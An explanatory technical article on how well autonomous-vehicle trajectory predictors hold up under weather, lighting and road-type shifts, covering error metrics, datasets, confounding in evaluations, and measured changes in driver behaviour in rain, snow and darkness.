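# Robustness of vehicle trajectory prediction to weather, lighting and road type

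## What a trajectory predictor does and how its errors are scored

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, predicts where a road user, usually another vehicle, will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these predictions because braking and steering take time, so whether a gap in traffic is safe to enter depends on where the other cars will be when the self-driving car gets there. Almost all current predictors are neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic, and most of the public recordings come from a handful of cities.

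A trajectory predictor is robust if its forecasts stay good when conditions change. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for robustness. Forecasts should stay consistent when the observed past is slightly wrong, for example because of a noisy sensor, and the model should have learned relationships that still hold on data unlike its training data. Rain, snow, darkness and unfamiliar roads can make both requirements harder to meet.

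### From sensors to a plan

Suppose a car 40 m ahead of a self-driving vehicle is approaching a T-junction. The vehicle first detects the car with its sensors. Cameras record colour and shape but give a poor estimate of distance. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, locates the car accurately, though its range is typically 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures speed directly, but it returns fewer points and places them less precisely. These figures come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), whose dataset of the same name combines all three sensors.

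A detection network then draws a three-dimensional box around the car in each frame of sensor data, and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a track, which records the car's past positions, speeds and headings. The predictor extends the track into the future, and the planner picks a path for the self-driving vehicle that avoids the car's predicted positions. If the box jumps half a metre sideways in heavy rain, the track contains a swerve the car never made, and the predictor may extend it.

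Hagenus and colleagues write the prediction step as

$$\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X)$$

where $X$ holds the states of all the road users in the scene at each observed moment, $\hat{Y}$ holds their forecast states over the following $T$ moments, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $M$. The neighbours belong in $X$ because drivers react to one another. Most models also take an HD map, a detailed digital map of lanes, boundaries, crossings and traffic rules.

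Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five recent predictors in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*. All five use the same inputs: the past positions, headings and speeds of the road users, and the layout of the road. None of these inputs describes rain, ice or darkness. Unless the designers add one that does, weather and light can affect the forecast only indirectly, by changing how people drive or by degrading the tracks and the map.

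The predictor outputs a set of candidate paths, each with a probability. It needs more than one because, if the driver at the T-junction has not indicated, the car could turn left or right, and its track is not enough to determine which. The five models that Salehi and colleagues tested each produce six paths.

### The main kinds of model

The simplest predictor assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. It needs no training and does fairly well on ordinary driving. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, found that it was 1.70 m off after three seconds on nuScenes. Social LSTM, an early neural predictor, was 1.61 m off even after they subtracted its tracking error. The assumption works badly on harder scenes. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, measured an average final error of 17.44 m after six seconds on a dataset they had selected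 for sharp turns, hard braking and lane changes.

Recurrent networks process the track one time step at a time and carry a running summary forward. The most common type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much an LSTM improves when it is given more than past motion. With only the past second of motion, the best of the LSTM's six predicted paths was off by an average of 2.63 m over eight seconds. Adding the map cut that error to 1.54 m, and also adding traffic signals and a model of the interactions between road users cut it to 1.34 m. Most of the improvement came from the map, which matters on roads that the map or the training data covers badly.

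Other designs feed the map to the network as an image. Trajectron++, built by Salzmann and colleagues, combines an LSTM with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The convolutional network processes an overhead map image rotated to match the vehicle's heading. Trajectron++ also forecasts acceleration and steering rate and computes positions from them, so it never predicts a car moving sideways. This method assumes that the tyres do not slip, which is more likely to hold on dry asphalt than on ice.

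Transformers now lead the benchmarks. They use attention, a learned weighting, to relate every element of a scene to every other, and they usually receive the map as lines and points. *Mind the Noise* (2026), a study of how such models cope with noisy data, reports that they are more accurate than recurrent networks. DeMo++, one of the strongest, handles the broad intention (such as going straight or turning left) separately from the detailed motion and then combines the two.

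All of these models start from tracks, but another family starts from camera images and learns perception and planning together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys the designs, and *MTR-VP* (2025), for example, combines image encoding with the prediction of several trajectories. In such a system, a wet lens or a dark street changes the input pixels.

### The error measures

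To score a forecast, one waits until the future has happened and measures the distance. Let $s^*_t$ be the true position at step $t$, $s^k_t$ the position on candidate path $k$, and $T$ the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) of a path, both in metres, are

$$\text{ADE}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s^k_t - s^*_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}_k = \lVert s^k_T - s^*_T\rVert$$

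When a model offers $K$ paths, the common practice is to score only the closest one:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \text{ADE}_k, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \text{FDE}_k$$

For example, a predictor might output two candidate paths, each scored at five moments. Path A drifts away from the true path, with errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, so its ADE is 0.6 m and its FDE is 1.0 m. Path B runs parallel to the true path, always 0.5 m off, so its ADE and FDE are both 0.5 m. The minADE and minFDE are therefore both 0.5 m, and path A affects neither.

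Ettinger and colleagues define minADE as the smallest average error of any path, whereas Salehi and colleagues define it as the average error of the path with the closest endpoint. In the example, B is the best path under both definitions. If there were a third path with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 m, minADE would be 0.26 m under the first definition and still 0.5 m under the second.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate path ends within a set distance $d$ of the truth. Over $N$ cases,

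$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{number of cases with minFDE} > d}{N}$$

Argoverse 2 sets $d$ at 2 m. The Waymo benchmark of Ettinger and colleagues has separate limits for sideways and lengthways error, because a sideways error can mean the wrong lane, while a lengthways error means only the wrong speed. Both limits vary with the vehicle's speed and with how far ahead its position is predicted. Miss rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

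None of these measures uses the probabilities. The Brier-FDE (Brier-minFDE in full) adds a penalty for them:

$$\text{Brier-FDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the path with the closest endpoint. If path B had probability 0.1, the score would be 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. With probability 0.9 it would be 0.51.

Published scores suggest that models are not good at assigning probabilities to their predicted paths. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition, had a minFDE of 1.36 and a Brier-FDE of 1.92 in the leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues reproduce. The difference of 0.56 is the average penalty on its probabilities. A model that gave each of its six paths a probability of one-sixth would incur a penalty of 0.69, so the winner's probabilities were only modestly better than equal ones.

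Negative log-likelihood goes further and scores the whole set of paths. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, place a bell curve with a variance of one square metre around each forecast position and ask how probable the true path was under the mixture. After they subtract a constant, so that a perfect forecast scores zero, their formula reduces to

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s^k_t - s^*_t\rVert^2\right)$$

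with $c_k$ the probability of path $k$. If A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, the example scores 1.04. Swapping the probabilities lowers it to 0.66. Salzmann and colleagues use a relative of this measure: they draw 2,000 sample paths from the model, fit a smooth density to them and evaluate the true path under that.

A more obvious way to use the probabilities is to average the ADE of all the paths, weighted by probability. Malinin and colleagues also report this measure, but they show that a bad forecast can get the best score. At a T-junction where left and right are equally likely, a model can minimise its expected score by forecasting a path straight ahead, where no car will go. In their numerical example, two likely outcomes are 20 units apart, and a forecast halfway between them gets a better weighted score (101.5) than a forecast that includes both (201.5). Those figures fit squared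 distances. With plain distances, the halfway forecast still scores better, but the gap shrinks to roughly 10.0 against 10.4. Negative log-likelihood reverses the order, with 50.75 for the halfway forecast and 1.09 for the one that includes both outcomes.

### What the minimum hides

Only someone who already knows the future can pick the closest path, so the planner has to work with the probabilities, and its errors are much larger. For DeMo++ on clean Argoverse 2 data, Salehi and colleagues report a final error of 1.12 m for the best of six paths and 3.70 m for the path that the model ranked first. The miss rate rises from 12% to 55% on the same scenes.

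This matters for any comparison across weather or places. Suppose a model's six paths cover what the car does as well in snow as in clear weather, but the model gives more probability to the wrong paths in snow. The minFDE and miss rate would not change, so a study that reported only those metrics would find the model robust.

The minimum also falls as the number of guesses, $K$, rises. Ettinger and colleagues found that the minADE of their best LSTM kept improving as it produced more paths. To correct for this, they proposed mean average precision (mAP), which measures how reliably a model's confident forecasts are right, averaged over eight shapes of path from straight ahead to U-turn. mAP stopped improving at three paths for forecasts of three and five seconds, and at six paths for eight seconds. Waymo's *interaction prediction* challenge ranks entries by a softened version of mAP, and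 *MotionLM* (2023), which describes a predictor built like a language model, treats minADE and minFDE on the Waymo data as supplementary. Studies of robustness still mostly report the distance errors, so a reader has to check $K$ before comparing two results. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report an error of 11.0 m for the constant-velocity baseline and 1.34 m for the best LSTM, but the baseline had one guess and the LSTM had six.

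Readers comparing errors also need to check the forecast length. Wilson and colleagues trained and tested one model, WIMP, on each generation of Argoverse. Its minFDE was 1.14 m on the first, which requires three-second forecasts, and 2.91 m on the second, which requires six-second forecasts and has harder scenes.

The common measures also have a gap when vehicles interact, because they take the minimum error separately for each vehicle. The best path for one car may assume that the other yields, while the other's best path assumes that it does not. Both forecasts then score well, although they cannot happen together. Ettinger and colleagues define joint versions of the measures, which select one combined future for the whole group. Hagenus and colleagues also list measures that need no true path, such as the rate at which forecasts leave the road or collide with neighbours. A lower score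 on any of these measures does not by itself show that the car drives more safely.

### The public datasets and their condition labels

Studies in this area often use the same four public datasets. Comparing errors in rain and dry weather, or at night and during the day, requires knowing the weather and lighting in each recording.

| Dataset | Observed / forecast | Places | Information for the model | Weather and time-of-day labels |
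|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (motion forecasting) | 5 s / 6 s, 10 per second | Six US cities | Tracks; HD map with lanes, crossings and drivable area | None listed |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s / 8 s, 10 per second | Six US cities | Tracks with 3D boxes; HD map; traffic-signal states | None listed |
| nuScenes | 20 s scenes, annotated twice per second | Boston and Singapore | Camera, lidar and radar data; 3D boxes; semantic map | Only in written scene descriptions |
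| Shifts | 5 s / 5 s, 5 per second | Six locations in Russia, Israel and the US | Tracks; HD map with speed limits and traffic lights; ready-made map images | Tags on every scene |

Wilson and colleagues chose scenes throughout Argoverse 2 partly for interesting weather, including rain and snow, but the contents they list for a forecasting scenario include no weather or time-of-day label. The forecasting scenarios also contain no images, so researchers cannot sort them by visible conditions. The Waymo data contain the most detail about the traffic situation, including stop signs and speed bumps, but Ettinger and colleagues describe no field for weather or time of day.

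In nuScenes, annotators wrote a short description of each scene, which may include "rain" at the end. Caesar and colleagues report that 19.4% of the annotated frames are in rain and 11.6% are at night. In the 5.5-hour dataset, that is about an hour of rain and under 40 minutes of darkness. Searching the descriptions will find those scenes but will not distinguish drizzle from a downpour.

Shifts is the only one of the four with proper labels. Each scene has tags for precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow), sun phase (daylight, twilight or astronomical night), season and location.

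The datasets also differ in how clean their tracks are, which matters for studying the effects of bad weather. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks offline, with software that could use frames from after each moment as well as before it. This processing, which a car on the road cannot do, removes much of the perception noise that rain or darkness might add. The Shifts tracks come from the perception system running on board the cars. Argoverse 2 lies somewhere between the two, and researchers disagree about how clean its tracks are. Salehi and colleagues treat them as a noise-free baseline. Wilson and colleagues, who made them, smoothed the positions and suppressed short-lived tracks, but still warn of errors typical of a real-time tracker.

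## What counts as an environmental shift, and why its effect is hard to isolate

Most predictors have no input for weather or light, so what they learn about either depends on the recordings in their training data. Let $x$ stand for the observed tracks and the map, $y$ for the future path, and $w$ for the weather, light or road surface. An environmental shift is a difference in $w$, or in the place and its roads, between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

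### What a model learns without knowing the weather

The future paths that follow a given situation are a blend over conditions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_w p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid x)$$

The term $p(y\mid x,w)$ describes how drivers proceed from situation $x$ in condition $w$, and $p(w\mid x)$ is how often condition $w$ occurs in situation $x$. A model trained on pairs of $x$ and $y$, without $w$, can at best learn the left-hand side, which is an average over the conditions in its training data.

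Suppose a car approaches an amber light at a certain speed. On a dry road, 80% of drivers carry on, but on snow only 30% do. If 5% of the training examples of this situation come from snow, the model's best forecast is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30%, or 77.5%, whatever the weather. That is 2.5 percentage points too low on a dry road and 47.5 points too high on snow. In a city where half of these approaches happen on snow, the correct average would be 55%, even though drivers there respond to snow as the drivers in the training data did.

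The weight in the formula is $p(w\mid x)$ rather than $p(w)$ because tracks give some information about the weather. Suppose 60% of cars approach slowly on snow and 10% do on dry roads. If 5% of all approaches are on snow, then 24% of the slow approaches are on snow. A model can therefore infer the weather from the speed of the traffic, but only partly.

Unfamiliar roads are a different problem because the map already describes most of what is new about them. A model trained without roundabouts still receives a roundabout's shape as part of its input $x$, but it has no training examples near that $x$.

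### Four ways a condition changes the error

A condition can change the mix of scenes, $p(x)$, while drivers respond to each situation as before. For example, the nuScenes data come from two cities, Boston and Singapore, with different mixes of scenes. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), which breaks driving data into types of sub-scene, found that combined sub-scenes occurred on average more than 2,000 times each in the Singapore data and fewer than 1,000 times in the Boston data. Boston still had more cases of a vehicle driving ahead and more approaches to a crossing. A model could do worse in one city merely because situations that are hard to predict come up more often there.

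Behaviour shift is a change in how drivers move, given the same observed past and map. For example, snow may make drivers stop at an amber light they would otherwise drive through.

Input corruption distorts the $x$ that the predictor receives, even though the traffic may be unchanged. For example, a vehicle's track may show a false swerve in heavy rain, and a model trained on clean tracks may treat the swerve as the start of a lane change.

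Finally, the recorded "true" path can be wrong, which changes the score but not the forecast. In one nuScenes example from *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026), the model forecast that a car would continue straight along an open road. The recorded path was labelled "straight" but drifted left, so the forecast counted as an error. The record alone is not enough to show whether the car really drifted. This matters when comparing day and night because, as Caesar and colleagues note, annotators find poorly visible objects harder to mark at night. If night-time records were typically 0.3 m off, a forecast that matched the car's real path would still show an error of about 0.3 m.

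Statisticians usually distinguish only two kinds of change, one in the inputs ($X$ shift) and one in the outcomes given the inputs ($Y\mid X$ shift). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) names three causes of $Y\mid X$ shift: changed measurement errors, changed behaviour, and unrecorded factors whose frequency has changed. In driving, these correspond to input corruption, behaviour shift and a different share of snowy days. All three can produce the same rise in error, but they need different repairs. For example, better tracking does not help the model predict drivers who brake earlier, and adding snow as a model input does not remove a false swerve from a track.

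### Attacks and rare manoeuvres are different problems

The survey by Hagenus and colleagues divides robustness into adversarial and natural. Adversarial robustness is robustness to small input changes that an attacker selects for maximum damage. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that obey vehicle physics and resemble normal driving. Errors from bad weather fit neither class well. No attacker selects them, so a model's error under attack is a poor guide to its typical error in rain. They also need not obey vehicle physics, because the detected box around a car can jump sideways in a way the car can't.

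Hagenus and colleagues also sort tests of a model into those that use slices of the data, such as scenes from one region, and those that use perturbed data, in which researchers have altered the tracks or the map. Slices recorded in real rain or darkness can contain all four of the changes above, whereas perturbed tracks imitate only input corruption. To improve a model, researchers can select its training scenes differently, add perturbed scenes, change its architecture, or modify the network after training, for example by deleting some of its weights. Among the 17 papers in the survey, perturbation was the most common approach and none modified a trained network. The survey's examples of slices are safety-critical situations, types of trajectory and places. It mentions weather as a possible cause of noisy headings.

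A predictor can fail on rare manoeuvres even in clear weather and daylight. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which presents a method for detecting distribution shift, tests environmental shifts and motion shifts separately, using a different dataset for each. For environmental shifts, it uses the weather, city and time-of-day tags in the Shifts dataset. For motion shifts, it removes left turns, right turns or high speeds from the Argoverse training data and then tests on them. The motion test does not involve behaviour shift in the sense used here, because drivers' habits stay the same.

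*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) held out the riskiest 20% of its Waymo scenes, using a score built from measures such as time to collision. For MTR, a transformer that led the Waymo leaderboard at the time, the average error rose only from 0.72 m to 0.74 m, but the number of collisions per predicted path, counted against the recorded paths of other road users, rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Weather and light played no part in the selection. If a set of rainy recordings contained more of these risky scenes, a researcher could easily attribute the extra collisions to the rain.

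### How night can look easier than day

Confounding occurs when two conditions change together, so that a measured difference cannot be credited to either. Light and traffic are an obvious pair. In this invented example, the predictor is 0.1 m worse at night in both kinds of traffic:

| | Error in dense traffic | Error in sparse traffic | Share of dense scenes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
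| Day | 1.0 m | 0.4 m | 80% | 0.88 m |
| Night | 1.1 m | 0.5 m | 20% | 0.62 m |

The averages rank the two conditions in the wrong order because most night scenes have sparse traffic, which is easier to predict. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each condition had equal numbers of dense and sparse scenes, the averages would be 0.70 m by day and 0.80 m at night, restoring the 0.1 m difference.

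Cai and colleagues generalise this correction. Let $P$ be the day data and $Q$ the night data, let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the average error in situation $x$ in each, and let $S$ be a set of situations common to both. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first and last terms measure the effect of a different scene mix, and the middle term compares day with night on the same situations. Cai and colleagues weight each situation in $S$ in proportion to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its frequencies in the two datasets. In the example, this weighting produces a mix of half dense and half sparse scenes. The three terms are then −0.18, +0.10 and −0.18 m, which add up to the misleading −0.26 m.

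Real scenes do not fall into two classes, so the method trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and gives little weight to scenes it can place with confidence. Cai and colleagues tried this on census records and satellite images, not traffic. In driving, the middle term would still combine behaviour shift, input corruption and errors in the ground-truth paths, along with any difference the researcher left out of $x$. An average over $S$ can also hide a large drop in performance on a small group of scenes. A later paper, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), therefore tests whether performance has dropped sharply in any subgroup and then which shifted variables explain the drop.

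A case similar to the invented example appears in real data. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) rescored entries to the nuScenes detection challenge with two metrics. The usual one, mAP, measures how well a system detects objects, and higher is better. For the other, PKL, a neural planner receives the detected boxes and the local map. PKL measures how far the resulting plan departs from the true route, so lower is better. The table gives the mAP and median PKL for three detectors. MonoDIS uses only cameras, and the other two use only lidar.

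| Scenes | MEGVII | MonoDIS | Noah |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 1.79 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Night | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 1.22 | 0.39 / 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.42 / 1.12 | 0.28 / 2.52 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| 1–10 objects | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.12 |
| 11–20 objects | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.30 |

In rain, both scores worsened for every detector. At night, the detection score fell steeply while the planning score improved. Guo and colleagues call the improvement surprising and suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which may make planning simpler. Their breakdown by number of objects supports this explanation, since PKL is low in scenes with few objects and rises with the number of objects.

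The same breakdown complicates the detection result, because mAP is also lower in sparse scenes. MEGVII scores 0.38 in scenes with at most ten objects, almost exactly its score at night, so having fewer objects might account for much of its apparent weakness in the dark. MonoDIS has a night-time PKL of 1.22, which is better than its overall figure but worse than its figure in either group of sparse scenes. If most night scenes had 20 objects or fewer, darkness would be making the camera-based plans worse, despite the better night-time figure. Guo and colleagues tabulated light and object count separately, so their figures can't be used to separate the two effects.

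Errors are not always lower at night. In highway work zones, *WorkIng* (2026) reports that the average path error of VAD, a camera-based planner, rose from 0.62 m by day to 0.94 m at night, and its collision rate rose from 1.87% to 2.16%. The paper attributes the rise to poorer perception in low light. This is plausible because VAD relies on cameras, but comparing day and night averages does not rule out that the scenes also differed.

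### Place, selection and labels

Other things besides traffic density vary with weather and light, and road type may be one of them. In *PAVE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) forecast the recording car's own path from camera images and its past motion. They report errors by weather, light and road type, one factor at a time. The average error was higher in rain than in clear weather (1.76 m against 1.49 m), but the final error was lower (7.59 m against 8.39 m). Road type could explain this drop. The final error was 11.38 m on highways and 4.59 m on urban roads, so a rainy set with 12 percentage points fewer highway scenes would have a final error about 0.8 m lower for that reason alone. The average error on the full dataset, 1.47 m, is lower than the error in either clear weather or rain. That is hard to explain if one model produced all the figures on one set of scenes, and separate training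 for each condition may be the reason.

In nuScenes, lighting is correlated with location. *PreSight* (2024) divided the dataset by district and had to move part of Singapore's Holland Village, including 32 night scenes, into the training set to balance day and night. Without this step, a comparison between districts would partly be a comparison between day and night. The dataset also has few night scenes. *See through the Dark* (2025) counts 84 in the training split and 15 in the validation split. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so any night-time result on the validation split is based on five minutes of driving.

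The way researchers choose scenes can create a link between weather and difficulty that does not exist on the road. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes by hand, some for dense traffic or dangerous situations and some for variety in weather and light. They could pick a rainy scene for its weather alone, but were more likely to pick a clear daytime scene for its traffic. The rainy scenes in the dataset may therefore be easier than the clear ones, even if rain makes no difference to traffic in general.

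Imprecise labels also make the effect harder to isolate. In nuScenes, "rain" covers any scene with raindrops on the windscreen, whether or not rain is falling. Some "rainy" scenes therefore have nearly normal visibility, which biases the measured effect of rain towards zero.

### A small drop is not a low error

Even a clean comparison doesn't settle what should count as robust. A weak predictor can degrade little because its predictions were already poor (*ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained several models on a subset of the Waymo data and held out the 15% of scenes that were riskiest for the self-driving car. The final error (minFDE) of a simple model that had no information about the map or neighbouring road users rose 3%, from 10.96 m to 11.29 m. The error of Wayformer, a large transformer, rose 11%, from 2.11 m to 2.36 m.

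The simple model is more stable than Wayformer by percentage, but its errors are almost five times as large, too large for use in a car. In metres it is less stable, since its error grew by 0.33 m and Wayformer's by 0.24 m. Navarro and colleagues therefore score quality and stability separately. A planner has to work with the total error in the rain, however little it grew from dry weather, so a study that reports only a percentage drop leaves out the more important number.

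### Comparisons that isolate one condition

Researchers usually train a model in one condition, then compare its error on new scenes from that condition with its error on scenes from another. This comparison can confuse the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new scenes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, gives an example using photographs of wheat. Some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to detect, so a detector trained on European photographs might do badly in North America even if North American training data would not have helped it.

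Keeping the test scenes fixed and changing the training data helps isolate the effect of a shift. Suppose a model trained only on dry roads has an error of 1.0 m on dry scenes and 1.4 m on snowy ones. A second model, trained on the same number of scenes but with some snowy ones included, has an error of 1.3 m on the same snowy test set. The usual comparison, between the first model's dry and snowy errors, would put the effect of the shift at 0.4 m, but only 0.1 m of that comes from the lack of snow in training. Snowy scenes are harder for both models, and more snow data of the same kind might not help much. *WILDS* calls this a mixed-to-test comparison. It needs enough labelled scenes from the shifted condition for both training and testing, which most driving datasets don't have for snow.

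This design measures how much unfamiliar conditions worsen prediction. To test whether darkness itself makes prediction harder, researchers need the same traffic in both lights, which they can get by editing the images. *RoCA* (2025) tests planners on nuScenes validation scenes with artificial low light and motion blur. The nuScenes-C benchmark, which *See through the Dark* uses for a different perception task, lowers brightness and contrast and adds random noise. The vehicles and their true paths stay the same, so any extra error must come from the altered images. But because the paths don't change, this method can't measure how people drive at night, and dimming a daytime photograph does not add headlight glare.

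A simulator can also vary the traffic. In *CARLA-Round*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) combined each of five weather and light conditions with each of five traffic densities at one simulated roundabout. The average error rose from 0.28 m at clear noon to 0.42 m in hard rain, and from 0.24 m in the sparsest traffic to 0.48 m in the densest. This design breaks the link between weather and density, but the simulated drivers respond to weather only as programmed, for example by slowing 20% in hard rain. Their tracks are also nearly perfect, so the experiment leaves out input corruption. The test set has 68 trajectories for 25 combinations, fewer than three each on average, so the smaller differences could well be due to chance.

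On real roads, the closest equivalent would be to record the same junction in wet and dry weather, or before and after dark, and compare scenes with similar speeds and traffic. For other conditions, Navarro and colleagues avoid new recordings by dividing one existing dataset by a chosen property, which keeps the sensors and data format the same. Researchers could divide Shifts by its weather tags in the same way, but they would still need to match the rainy and dry scenes on traffic and place.

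## How weather and light change driving, and predictors that are told the conditions

Road authorities record traffic at fixed points all year, so their data can be used to compare driving on the same road in different weather, which most driving datasets can't offer. These measurements show how much driving changes with the weather, and the size of that change limits how much a predictor can gain from a weather input.

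### Speed, following distance and lane position

*Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* (Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh, 2016) analyses almost 60 million passes by passenger cars at 25 points on Swedish roads. It excludes summer, rush hours and late night, when different people drive. The table gives the change in average speed compared with clear weather on the same road, in the same month and the same light.

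| Road and light | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Unlit road, daylight | −0.7 km/h | −2.5 km/h |
| Unlit road, darkness | −1.5 km/h | −6.4 km/h |
| Road with lighting, daylight | −0.4 km/h | −1.7 km/h |
| Road with lighting, darkness | +0.1 km/h | −1.4 km/h |

Average speed fell most in snow on dark, unlit roads, by about 7% from the 93 km/h that drivers averaged there on clear nights. The true effects are probably larger, because Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh counted a whole hour as snowy if any weather reading in it showed snow, and some of those hours were mostly clear.

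Darkness alone had no clear effect on speed. On unlit roads in clear weather, the raw average speed was 2.1 km/h higher at night than by day, but the roads differ in speed limit and in how much of their traffic comes at night. When Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh compared each road with itself in the same month, the difference shrank to 1.0 km/h. None of their tests for an effect of light stayed statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. *Blind haste*, a study of speeding, found that drivers broke the limit more often in dimmer light and less often in heavier rain or snow. Both effects were small, with sunlight accounting for about 2% of the variation in speeding and precipitation for about 0.1%.

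Studies of driving in fog have conflicting results. *Blind haste* found more speeding in fog, whereas *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* found lower average speeds and longer gaps between vehicles, though speeds and gaps both changed more in rain. Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior*, describe two driving-simulator studies in which drivers left more room in fog. Fog also slowed drivers in one of these studies but hardly did so in the other.

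Official US figures include much larger speed changes than the Swedish ones. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, which summarizes earlier studies, reports that average freeway speed drops by 3–16% in heavy rain and 5–40% in heavy snow. On main roads with traffic lights, average speed drops by 10–25% on wet surfaces and 30–40% on snow or slush.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*, compared driving on dry and snow-covered road in tests on a highway in Heilongjiang, in the far north-east of China. Average speed fell from 82.6 to 51.4 km/h, a drop near the top of these ranges, and the average gap to the car ahead grew from 38.5 to 52.3 m. At those speeds, the time gap more than doubled, from 1.7 to 3.7 seconds. Drivers' reaction time rose from 1.12 to 1.89 seconds. The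 contrast with Sweden may be partly due to definitions, since the Swedish category covers any hour with falling snow and the Chinese one covers snow on the road.

Bad weather can make vehicle speeds more uniform while making the gaps between vehicles more varied. In Sun and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of speed fell from 8.2 to 5.6 km/h on snow, and FHWA reports that the variance of speed can fall by 25% in rain. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* found that the spread of gaps between vehicles widened in rain and fog. How weather conditions rank by their effect on driving can also differ from place to place. At the entrance to a long tunnel in Shanghai, *Analysis of Car-Following Behaviors under Different Conditions on the Entrance Section* found longer time gaps in rain than in snow, in both free-flowing and jammed traffic.

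Weather also changes where vehicles drive on the road. Wang, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rainfall on Vehicle Trajectory Patterns and Sideslip Risk*, filmed a curved stretch of highway in China in clear and rainy weather and sorted the paths by radius and by position in the lane. Rain changed the paths more in the inside and outside lanes than in the middle lane, and more for trucks than for cars. *Investigating Combined Impact of Adverse Road-Weather Conditions and Heavy Vehicles* found that at one junction, drivers in the lane beside the central island normally kept different gaps from those in the next lane, but the difference disappeared when snow covered the road. The paper attributes this to drivers no longer using the lane for overtaking because snow hid its edge. An HD map would still show both lanes, and a predictor trained in clear weather would predict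 that cars use them as usual.

### Why identical tracks can lead to different futures

Friction limits how quickly a car can slow down or turn. The tyres can push against the road with a force of at most $\mu mg$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the car's mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². To stop, the car has to lose all its kinetic energy over the braking distance $d$:

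$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2=\mu mg\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Sun and colleagues put the friction coefficient $\mu$ at 0.7–0.8 on dry roads and 0.1–0.3 on snow. From 50 km/h, the braking distance is about 14 m at $\mu = 0.7$ and 49 m at $\mu = 0.2$. With the reaction times they measured, a driver would also travel 16 m before braking on the dry road and 26 m on snow, for total stopping distances of about 30 m and 75 m.

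Drivers on dry roads rarely brake as hard as the grip allows. In Sun and colleagues' data, the maximum deceleration on dry roads was 3.2 m/s², less than half the 6.9 m/s² possible at a friction coefficient of 0.7. On snow, the maximum was 1.8 m/s², close to the limit of 2.0 m/s² at a coefficient of 0.2. The surface therefore affects braking much more on snow than on dry roads, where braking depends mainly on the driver's habits.

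Suppose two cars have each driven at a steady 50 km/h for the past five seconds, one on dry asphalt and the other on snow. A traffic light ahead turns red, and both drivers brake at the maximum rates just given. Five seconds later, the car on the dry road has stopped after 30 m. The car on snow has gone 47 m and is still moving at about 18 km/h. If both drivers had braked as hard as friction allows, the cars would have ended up 31 m apart instead of 17 m.

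A predictor with no weather input has to give both cars the same forecast. A single path that ends halfway between the two positions misses each by more than 8 m. Six candidate paths could include both outcomes, but the predictor would have no basis for judging which outcome is more likely.

Tracks usually contain more information than this about the surface, because drivers on snow usually adapt before they have to brake. The average gaps that Sun and colleagues measured almost equal the braking distances from the average speeds, which are 38 m on dry road and 52 m on snow, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2. The match could be a coincidence because friction on snow varies a lot, but the gap ahead of a car, like its speed, is a clue to the surface.

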